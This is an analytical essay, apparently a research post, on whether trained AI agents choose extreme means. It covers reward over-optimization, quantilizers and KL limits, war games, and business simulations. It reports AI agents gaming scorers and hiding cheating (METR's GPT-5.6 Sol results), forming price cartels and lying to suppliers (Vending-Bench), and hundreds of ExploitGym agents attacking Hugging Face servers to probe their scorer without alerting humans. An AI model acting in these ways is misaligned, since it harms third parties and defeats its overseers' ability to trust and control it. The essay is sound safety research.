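K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. The resulting law fitted very well (R² between 97% and 99%) in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

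They recommend letting the permitted divergence grow in line with ln(pM), because a smaller limit wastes possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimization. Doubling the data therefore raises the recommended limit by only about 0.7 nats. With 300,000 comparisons and an invented p of 1%, the rule gives 8.0 nats. That limit would let the software agent choose its extreme plan 90% of the time. The rule concerns average quality and assumes that quality follows a bell curve, with no rare disasters, so it isn't designed to prevent such choices.

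Over-optimization also appears in newer systems. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true score stayed near zero. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, for models that control robots, drawing more candidates makes selection increasingly favour those whose predicted scores are too high. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that performance similarly declines when training moves a model far from its starting point, even with methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

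Stronger selection doesn't have to reduce true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper proposes hedging, which balances a high proxy score against staying close to the original model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

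Hedging would make the lockout rarer by weakening selection, but lowering uncertain scores wouldn't help the software company much. The extreme plan's score is accurate, because the test suite really would report a pass, but the objective omits colleagues' control over their code. Most over-optimized outputs are bad without being extreme, like a legal answer full of pointless citations. These experiments show that selection can pick outputs that score well without serving the score's purpose, but it produces an extreme strategy only if the model proposes one and it scores well.

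### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit selection. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each action's chance proportional to its probability under a trusted distribution. That distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

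With q = 0.01, the top fraction holds 1% of the original probability, so each action in it becomes 100 times more likely when that fraction is scaled up to fill the whole distribution. The software agent would then choose its extreme plan 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody has specified what the harm is.

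An example shows how much performance a quantilizer gives up. Suppose that among 10,000 plans drawn from engineers, one changes the checker and locks colleagues out, scoring 0.999. Ten quietly change the checker without a lockout and score 0.97, and the next 89 are unusually good repairs that average 0.80. A typical plan scores 0.60. A quantilizer that picks at random from these best 100 plans averages 0.82, compared with 0.999 for a maximizer. It also changes the checker 11% of the time, a hundred times as often as the engineers do.

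A quantilizer would also miss many brilliant ideas. If only one engineer in a million would think of an elegant repair, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. MIRI acknowledges that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces both the risks and the benefits of advanced AI.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since choosing from n draws can make no output more than n times as likely. A KL limit is much weaker because it applies only to an average over plans, whereas the quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become. The 0.01-quantilizer is 4.6 nats from the engineers' distribution, and an optimizer with that same KL limit could choose the extreme plan 57% of the time.

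The quantilizer's guarantee weakens if it chooses one step at a time. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 14 steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times more likely. The guarantee then doesn't protect against a plan that had a one in 10,000 chance to begin with. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans avoids this problem, but the agent then has to judge each whole plan in advance.

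The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. If the highest-scoring plans in it are mostly bad, picking among them at random won't help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses a related agent that picks at random among situations with a high observed reward. The agent does well if situations where the true reward is high greatly outnumber those where the reward signal is wrong.

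Ordinary actions can also do good that the score doesn't measure. Suppose engineers usually back up their code before a repair, which takes time and doesn't help the suite pass. The top 1% of plans may leave the backup out. When engineers made risky repairs, the backups kept the expected harm low, but the quantilizer can choose the same repairs without the backups. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves a general version of this point. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much good the stated score leaves out. Without such a limit, imitation or full optimization may offer a better one.

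Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but its stated reward was for being far to the right, so a full optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, an optimizer made a one-legged robot lean forward until it fell, and in the third, an optimizer trapped a pinball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than optimizers by the true measure in all three tasks, but only a 0.01-quantilizer controlling the robot clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

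### Why a good imitator can't rule out strange behaviour

Quantilizers require access to the trusted distribution, but developers have only a model trained to predict people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference can make a KL limit ineffective.

One problem is that pretraining and a KL penalty in later training don't together guarantee a small KL(agent ‖ people), which developers need to keep an agent from doing what people never do. Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ model) small, so the model must give reasonable probability to whatever people do. The penalty limits KL(agent ‖ model). If engineers never choose a lockout, pretraining still hardly penalizes a model for giving it a probability of one in 10,000. An agent that locks people out 1% of the time is then only 0.04 nats from the model, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite.

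A model that imitates people carefully has good reason to give rare plans some probability. If a build server fails in a way no engineer has recorded, the model can't confidently predict what an engineer would do next. It should spread its probability over many options and give simple ones a larger share, because simple explanations are usually better.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). Their argument has four steps:

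1. Take any program that predicts engineers well, and write a second one that behaves the same until some event E happens and from then on chooses whatever maximizes a score U.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about engineers can favour the first.
3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's weight when E happens.
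4. Since this is true for every program the imitator considers, the imitator must give the maximizing behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its total belief, and an agent can adopt that behaviour at a divergence below Δ bits.

Their Theorem 1 states that, after an unprecedented event, some policy reaches any target below the maximum score while staying close to the imitator. According to the proof, its divergence in bits is less than

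K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, v is the target score, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. (The theorem as printed divides this sum by log 2, which makes the limit looser.)

If the total were 30 bits, about 21 nats would be enough for the agent to score near the maximum for the rest of its life. The agent could behave normally until the first simple event that had never occurred before, and then switch. More data about people hardly helps. It will include some of the simplest events that were previously unprecedented, but as data is added, the complexity of the simplest ones left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

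The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the limit, and training might never find it. The policy would be dangerous only if near-maximal scores required harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for a capable agent that could get the most reward by taking control of its reward signal.

### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as a reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

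The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each token of divergence. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built an agent that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though the researchers discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

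With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after that silence was the likely continuation. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on the same strategy and had moderate success.

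GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts in pairs and judged the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues also trained agents on longer conversations with the same total budgets, which lowered the divergence permitted per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget. A limit on the total is therefore a better guide to an agent's behaviour than an average per token.

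A budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The base model apparently gave this simple pattern more probability than people's behaviour justified, and the agent exploited that.

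They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. A silent teacher is useless and perhaps rude, but it doesn't reduce anyone's control. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the dangerous behaviour is simple because "maximize the score" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

### Does the theorem describe real models?

Cohen and colleagues propose a base model that would avoid the problem, building on the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it. If three plausible models give a lockout 2%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and an agent with any finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can never choose it. The imitator's probabilities across all actions usually add up to less than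 1, and it requests human help the rest of the time. With high probability, an agent's KL divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They also accept that it would limit how far an agent could exceed human performance and would sometimes have to stop and ask. Even a perfect version would rule out only what people never do. If real engineers lock out their colleagues one time in 10,000, a budget of 9.2 nats still allows an agent to do it every time.

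Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and real networks can err in the opposite direction, by being too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied networks that imitate experts in simulated movement tasks. In situations far from the demonstrations, these networks became extremely confident when they should have been unsure. A KL penalty then held the agent tightly to the network's guess, even when the guess was poor. A language model that behaved like this would leave less room for an optimizer to exploit, though its own confident guess could be harmful. But the result may not apply to language models, because these networks output continuous movements rather than words, and Mixtral did leave enough probability on silence for an agent to exploit.

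Public evidence on how far current training moves language models from their base models is thin and mostly indirect. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, small base models given up to 256 attempts could often solve problems that their trained versions solved more reliably. Raising an outcome's probability from one in 256 to certainty requires a divergence of at least 5.5 nats, less than the 9.2 needed for the extreme plan. This figure covers only whether the answer is right, and the divergence between the full texts can be larger because training may also change how the model writes and reasons.

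An agent's overnight task can also run to far more tokens than a maths solution. An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. To find out whether an agent's divergence is large enough to allow the extreme plan, its developers would have to measure total divergence over complete tasks and estimate how often the base model proposes such a plan.

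## Do language models choose as people do when the two are compared?

The calculations about selection assumed that a model proposes each plan about as often as people would choose it. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same decision and comparing how often each group picks each option. War games work well for this because players can choose something drastic without hurting anyone.

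### One naval crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and organised them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which small Chinese militia vessels face an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the team planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to military strikes.

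Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played separate games with the same briefing. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among a six-person team and then gave the team's decisions. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each setup.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ statistically significantly from the experts'. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. Even these matches are only approximate, because when about half the teams take an action, the rates in the 48 human games and the 80 simulated games must differ by roughly 18 percentage points to count as significantly different.

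The models' choices weren't always more violent than the experts'. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. In the second move, all three recommended a surge in defence production more often than the experts did.

The models represented differences between people poorly. When Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' decisions did not change significantly. The simulated discussions also had what they call a "farcical harmony". A model that portrays every team as equally agreeable could match the average expert and still give the wrong rate at which reckless teams do something terrible.

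Lamparth and colleagues told these models, which are now several generations old, to imitate human teams, so the experiment tests how well a model predicts experts. A model might choose differently as an agent with its own task. Unlike most later studies, though, this one had people play the same game.

### Nuclear crises without human players

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

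At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation, but a random event that Payne had built in to represent accidents turned it into all-out war.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. This is one of the clearer contrasts with real leaders, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis.

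A first nuclear strike would meet the definition of an extreme strategy if a real leader ordered it to win a territorial dispute. It may help to win, it overrides the interests of everyone it kills, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the models were playing a game, and people who play war games know that nobody will die. The models should therefore be compared with people in the same simulation, and Payne's tournament had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues mention that nuclear use increased in earlier war games when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models. This suggests that human players show more restraint, but those programs were not language models.

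Payne also says the earlier comparison with experts found models "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Lamparth and colleagues themselves say only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", which fits their mixed results better.

The models may have chosen nuclear strikes because they were playing a role. The instructions gave each leader a personality, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Claude referred in its reasoning to its "cunning and pragmatic nature". A model continuing a story about a cunning leader in a nuclear crisis might well have him use nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that the models may also have absorbed Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. In that case they were copying people who wrote about nuclear war rather than people who had to decide whether to start one.

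GPT-5.2's results fit better with the idea that it escalated to win. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, when continued restraint could mean certain defeat, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. Even then it tried to limit the damage, describing one set of strikes as avoiding population centres. Payne thinks training on human preferences gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, though he notes that an outsider can't prove this.

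The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of the rest of the story. An experiment could test whether the model is playing a part or choosing whatever wins by changing the leader's personality while keeping the rewards for winning the same, and then doing the reverse. The personality should matter more if the model is playing a part, and the rewards should matter more if it is choosing whatever wins.

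### A simulated year in business

Business simulations come closer to the work companies give agents. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored only on its final bank balance, according to TechFeed. A prompt used in these tests includes the instruction "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

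According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Between them, the three Anthropic models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 earned less and fixed prices less often, and Andon Labs saw none of the other behaviour from it.

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later model Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. It also planned to control a rival's prices by making him dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

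In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending test, with an average balance of about $11,182 over five solo runs. In the Arena, it came second with about $7,000, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400 and Kimi K3 at about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists Opus 5's methods, which included inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

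Sol was no more trustworthy. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded its competitors, who were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

People in business do all of this too, and some suppliers squeeze the companies that depend on them. Fable 5's plan for its competitor comes closest to an extreme strategy because it aimed to take away his control over his own prices, but people in business try such things often enough that it doesn't count as one. The simulations are therefore better evidence that models sometimes act like ruthless people than that models find strategies people wouldn't use.

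They are also poor evidence that models do whatever pays best. In an earlier Arena contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted genuine prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5 made more money, although it also joined price cartels. Opus 4.7's dishonesty looks more like a habit of acting as a hard-nosed trader than the result of a successful search for profit, but a handful of runs is too few to be sure.

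A person given the same instructions might behave just as badly. People playing a business board game in which only the final balance counts will often lie to other players and break a deal on the last turn, yet they can still be honest in real business. To learn whether models are unusually ruthless, researchers would have to give people the same prompt, suppliers and customers, and count their false quotes and unpaid refunds. None of these reports includes such a human comparison group.

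Even if people and models behaved equally badly in the simulation, the behaviour might be more worrying in the models. People rarely confuse a board game with a shop, because the differences are obvious. But an agent running a real shop may receive messages almost identical to those in the simulation. If it can't tell the two apart, or can but doesn't change its behaviour, it will treat real suppliers and customers the way it treated the simulated ones.

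### The first number that comes to mind

A more basic experiment bears on what "human-typical" means. When people name the first example they think of, it tends to fall between what is common and what they consider good. For instance, people estimated that the average person has 9.2 sugary drinks a week and that the ideal number is 2.4. On separate questions that asked for the first number that came to mind, the answers averaged 5.9.

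Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 similar questions and compared its answers with the earlier human ones. They measured how far the first answer had moved from the average towards the ideal:

shift = (average − first answer) / (average − ideal)

A shift of 0 means the first answer equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. For sugary drinks, the human shift was 0.48 and GPT-4's was 0.13.

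| Question | GPT-4: average / ideal / first answer | People: average / ideal / first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks in a week | 6.5 / 0 / 5.7 | 9.2 / 2.4 / 5.9 |
| Hours of exercise in a week | 7.5 / 8.4 / 4.6 | 4.0 / 5.6 / 6.3 |
| Percentage of students drinking underage | 32.6 / 0 / 5.2 | 35.8 / 13.7 / 33.0 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 / 2,000 / 3.7 | 2,226 / 1,900 / 1,859 |

GPT-4's first answer was on the ideal side of its average for 24 of 36 questions, which Sivaprasad and colleagues consider significant evidence of a pull towards the ideal. But the model's answer about calories suggests a simpler explanation. Most of its first answers were small numbers near 3, whatever the question. Small numbers tend to fall on the ideal side because the ideal is usually lower than the average (fewer lies, fewer drinks, less cheating). A program that answered "3" to every question would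 have been on the ideal side for 26 of the 36.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. In one version, the prompt said glubbing was healthy, and people who did more of it got better grades. In another, less was better. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 gave an average of 46.7 hours in the first version and 36.5 in the second. Its answers did not shift significantly when the list had no grades or random grades.

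*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), by Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, reports the same pull towards an ideal beyond GPT-4, in tests of 15 models on 500 concepts. The pull was stronger in larger models and after training on human preferences. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor, for example, it tended to recommend shorter recovery times than average. The researchers have only roughly separated the possible causes, so the ideals might come from the original training text, later training or both.

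These results are stronger evidence that models choose in a human-like way than that they make the same choices as people. People and models both seem to favour what is good as well as what is common, but they can disagree about what is good. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model gave an ideal of zero for 19 questions, while people did so for one. Across questions, the size of the model's shift was almost uncorrelated with the size of the human shift (−0.02), though the small-number problem makes this figure hard to interpret.

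A pull towards the ideal could make an agent behave better than people. If the software agent's ideal of an engineer includes respect for colleagues, the agent may lock them out even less often than real engineers do. But the glubbing experiment shows that a prompt can supply a new ideal. A prompt that defines good work as passing the test suite might pull the agent towards changing the checker.

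The glubbing results don't justify calling language models "value optimizers", as Sivaprasad does in a talk on this research. If GPT-4 had been choosing the best grade, it would have named the highest number on the list, probably around 70. Instead, its answer was less than two hours above the average. We would expect this from a habit of slightly favouring good examples, which doesn't involve comparing each answer's consequences.

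### Consistent preferences and the choice of means

Consistent preferences might be stronger evidence of optimizing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea can't be maximizing any fixed measure of value, because no ranking can describe her choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences form a consistent ranking.

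Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering only "A" or "B". Each model saw every selected pair 10 times in each order, to reduce the effect of order on its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted these choices with a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

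P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if x has an average value one point higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Values fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its other choices, compared with 50.3% for a program answering at random. More capable models were generally more consistent, and the largest ones produced circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. They also treated gambles more as the theory of rational choice prescribes, valuing a 50% chance of $100 closer to halfway between getting $100 and getting nothing.

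Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models have value systems and that maximizing those values shapes what the models write. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. A simple rule that rates more money above less and fewer deaths above more would also produce a consistent ranking, without predicting the results of any plan. The researchers could read the values from larger models' activations with a probe, but a probe alone can't show that the network uses those values.

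A consistent ranking can also be decent. An engineer may always prefer an honest repair to a note about the remaining failures, and prefer the note to a false pass with her colleagues locked out. Her choices would fit the formula well. Whether a model's values are human-like depends on what it ranks highly, and Mazeika and colleagues found disturbing cases, including models that valued themselves above humans. A human group answering the same questions would help in interpreting these cases, since people often put themselves before strangers too.

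The questions also show little about how a model would bring about the outcome it prefers. The model picks between two finished outcomes by answering with one letter, so it never has to find a plan, consider how the plan would affect other people, or carry it out. For example, an agent could consistently rank a passing test suite above a failing one and still never think of changing the checker.

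Experiments in which models choose actions provide a better test. A model that picks actions for their results should respond to changes in those results, but not to changes in presentation alone. By this standard, the models in the naval crisis were not very good maximizers. Their aggressiveness depended on whether they first wrote out a discussion among the players or named the team's actions directly, although the available actions were the same.

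GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline is harder to classify. The model was cautious in one game and launched nuclear strikes in another, which could be consistent with stable values. A player who wants to avoid both nuclear war and defeat could reasonably hold back while there is still time to recover and escalate when there isn't, without changing how she ranks the outcomes. A model with consistent preferences can therefore behave like a careful person in every test that leaves it a good alternative, and choose something drastic the first time it has none.

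## Does training on outcomes lead models to means a person would not use?

Most tasks offer a good alternative to drastic means, but training on outcomes often gives a model tasks it can't yet solve, and it rewards whatever passes the check. A model that does something drastic only when it has no good alternative may therefore be less safe than it seems. If later training does change a model's choice of means, contrary to the fourth premise, the change should be easiest to see on tasks the model can't yet solve.

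### How training finds a shortcut

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking as completing a task in an unintended way that earns more reward or makes the reward easier to get. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

An agent can acquire such a habit without comparing plans. During training it tries many behaviours, and training strengthens those that score well, so the search for effective behaviours happens before anyone uses the agent.

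An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the software agent changes the checker in 1% of its attempts and debugs honestly in the rest, and that attempts that change the checker pass 97% of the time. After each round of attempts, developers train the agent to reproduce the ones that passed. Each round therefore multiplies a plan's probability by its pass rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

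| Honest debugging passes | Share of checker changes after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1.6% | 2.6% | 55% |
| 10% | 9% | 49% | over 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% | over 99% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real training changes the agent more slowly, because it takes smaller steps and the agent also gets better at debugging. The shortcut has only a small advantage on easy tasks, but on an impossible task every attempt that passes is a cheat, so training can only strengthen cheating.

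The agent might learn the rule "if the tests keep failing, change the checker". That is still a heuristic, so the second premise could be true of a model even if the fourth is false.

OpenAI found signs of this process when it reviewed a training run for one of its internal research models. As the run went on, the model tried more often to find hidden files or evaluation code and to test the limits of its tools, and training reinforced these attempts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question.

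OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what the model did later, and the evidence comes from its own monitors. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether misbehaviour goes back to specific training runs.

### Three explanations for cheating

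A model that cheats might be pursuing the score, imitating people who cheat under pressure, or misjudging what its instructions permit, and these explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues the score | Its beliefs about what the scorer checks | It gives up its own score to help others |
| It imitates people who cheat under pressure | Impossible tasks, deadlines and colleagues who already cheat | It does what people under the same pressure would almost never do |
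| It misjudges what is permitted | A clear statement of the limits | It acknowledges a limit and then crosses it |

A model could pursue the score by representing the scorer and working out how to satisfy it, or by following habits that happened to score well in training. Only the first involves searching over outcomes. A model doing the second should look more mechanical, trying the same tricks even where they don't help.

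The insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues support a human-like account of how cheating spreads. Models trained to write insecure code became more broadly malicious, but not when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. If the models had learned only which outputs to produce, being asked should have made little difference. But it makes a big difference to what we can infer about a person's character, since someone who picks the lock on a stranger's front door is probably a burglar unless the stranger hired them to open it.

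By the same logic, an agent that has permission to change the checker during training should be less likely to cheat on other tasks. This is an inference, since the insecure-code experiments trained models on examples, not outcomes. Permission also would not stop the agent from changing the checker in the tasks where it applied.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long each would take a skilled person. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, but did not publish the rate. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

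Cheating made METR's measurement of Sol's time horizon nearly useless. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks because METR had no honest attempts on them.

This fits the invented example, where training reinforces a shortcut most when honest work seldom succeeds. It also fits imitation of people, since students are more tempted to copy an answer when they can't work it out.

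Misjudgement could explain some of the bug exploits, because a model might reasonably treat anything its tools allow as permitted. It explains the rest less well. Drawing on its own observations and incidents OpenAI had shared, METR noted that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. A model that mistook its misbehaviour for permitted behaviour would have little reason to hide it. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its GPT-5.6 documentation, as quoted by R&D World.

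METR cautions that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. An experiment that varied both the wording and whether cheating improved the score would do more to distinguish between the three explanations than another count of how often models cheat.

### Seven hundred agents and a scorer that wasn't there

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.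 They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could do. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

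The agents soon found a way to work out their flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about ExploitGym online, and they wrote in their chains of thought that a scorer would check how they got the flag, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents got their flags, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and the attack did not improve any agent's score.

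For the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR had AI agents tag the reasons each gave. The tags could overlap.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
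| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This is strong evidence for the first explanation. The agents acted on their beliefs about the scorer, even when those beliefs were false. A commenter on an essay that one of the investigators published in Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help with that.

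It still doesn't satisfy Turner's test for reward optimization, which requires a system to prefer reward without completing the task. In the message board's first hours, agents mostly helped one another find valid solutions. Many turned to the scorer after concluding that their task was impossible, so we can't infer from their behaviour what they would have preferred if a real solution had been available.

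Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their task, or set up ways to send information about the scorer to other agents after their own run ended. One called this altruistic. Others reasoned that they had little to lose because their chances were already close to zero. Even then, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

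That is easier to understand as something learned from people, and so are many of the excuses. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one agent wrote. Another recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and another, which had helped to start the attack, vetoed the idea as social engineering. People also draw lines in odd places after they have started to break the rules. (OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of contacting one another grew out of training in which they were supposed to collaborate, so not all of this needs to come from human text.)

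The comparison with humans does not hold for the group as a whole. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. It is hard to imagine most of 533 human security testers breaking into another company during an exam without any of them telling the examiner. But these agents were nearly all copies of one model, so if one accepted a plan, the rest were likely to accept it too.

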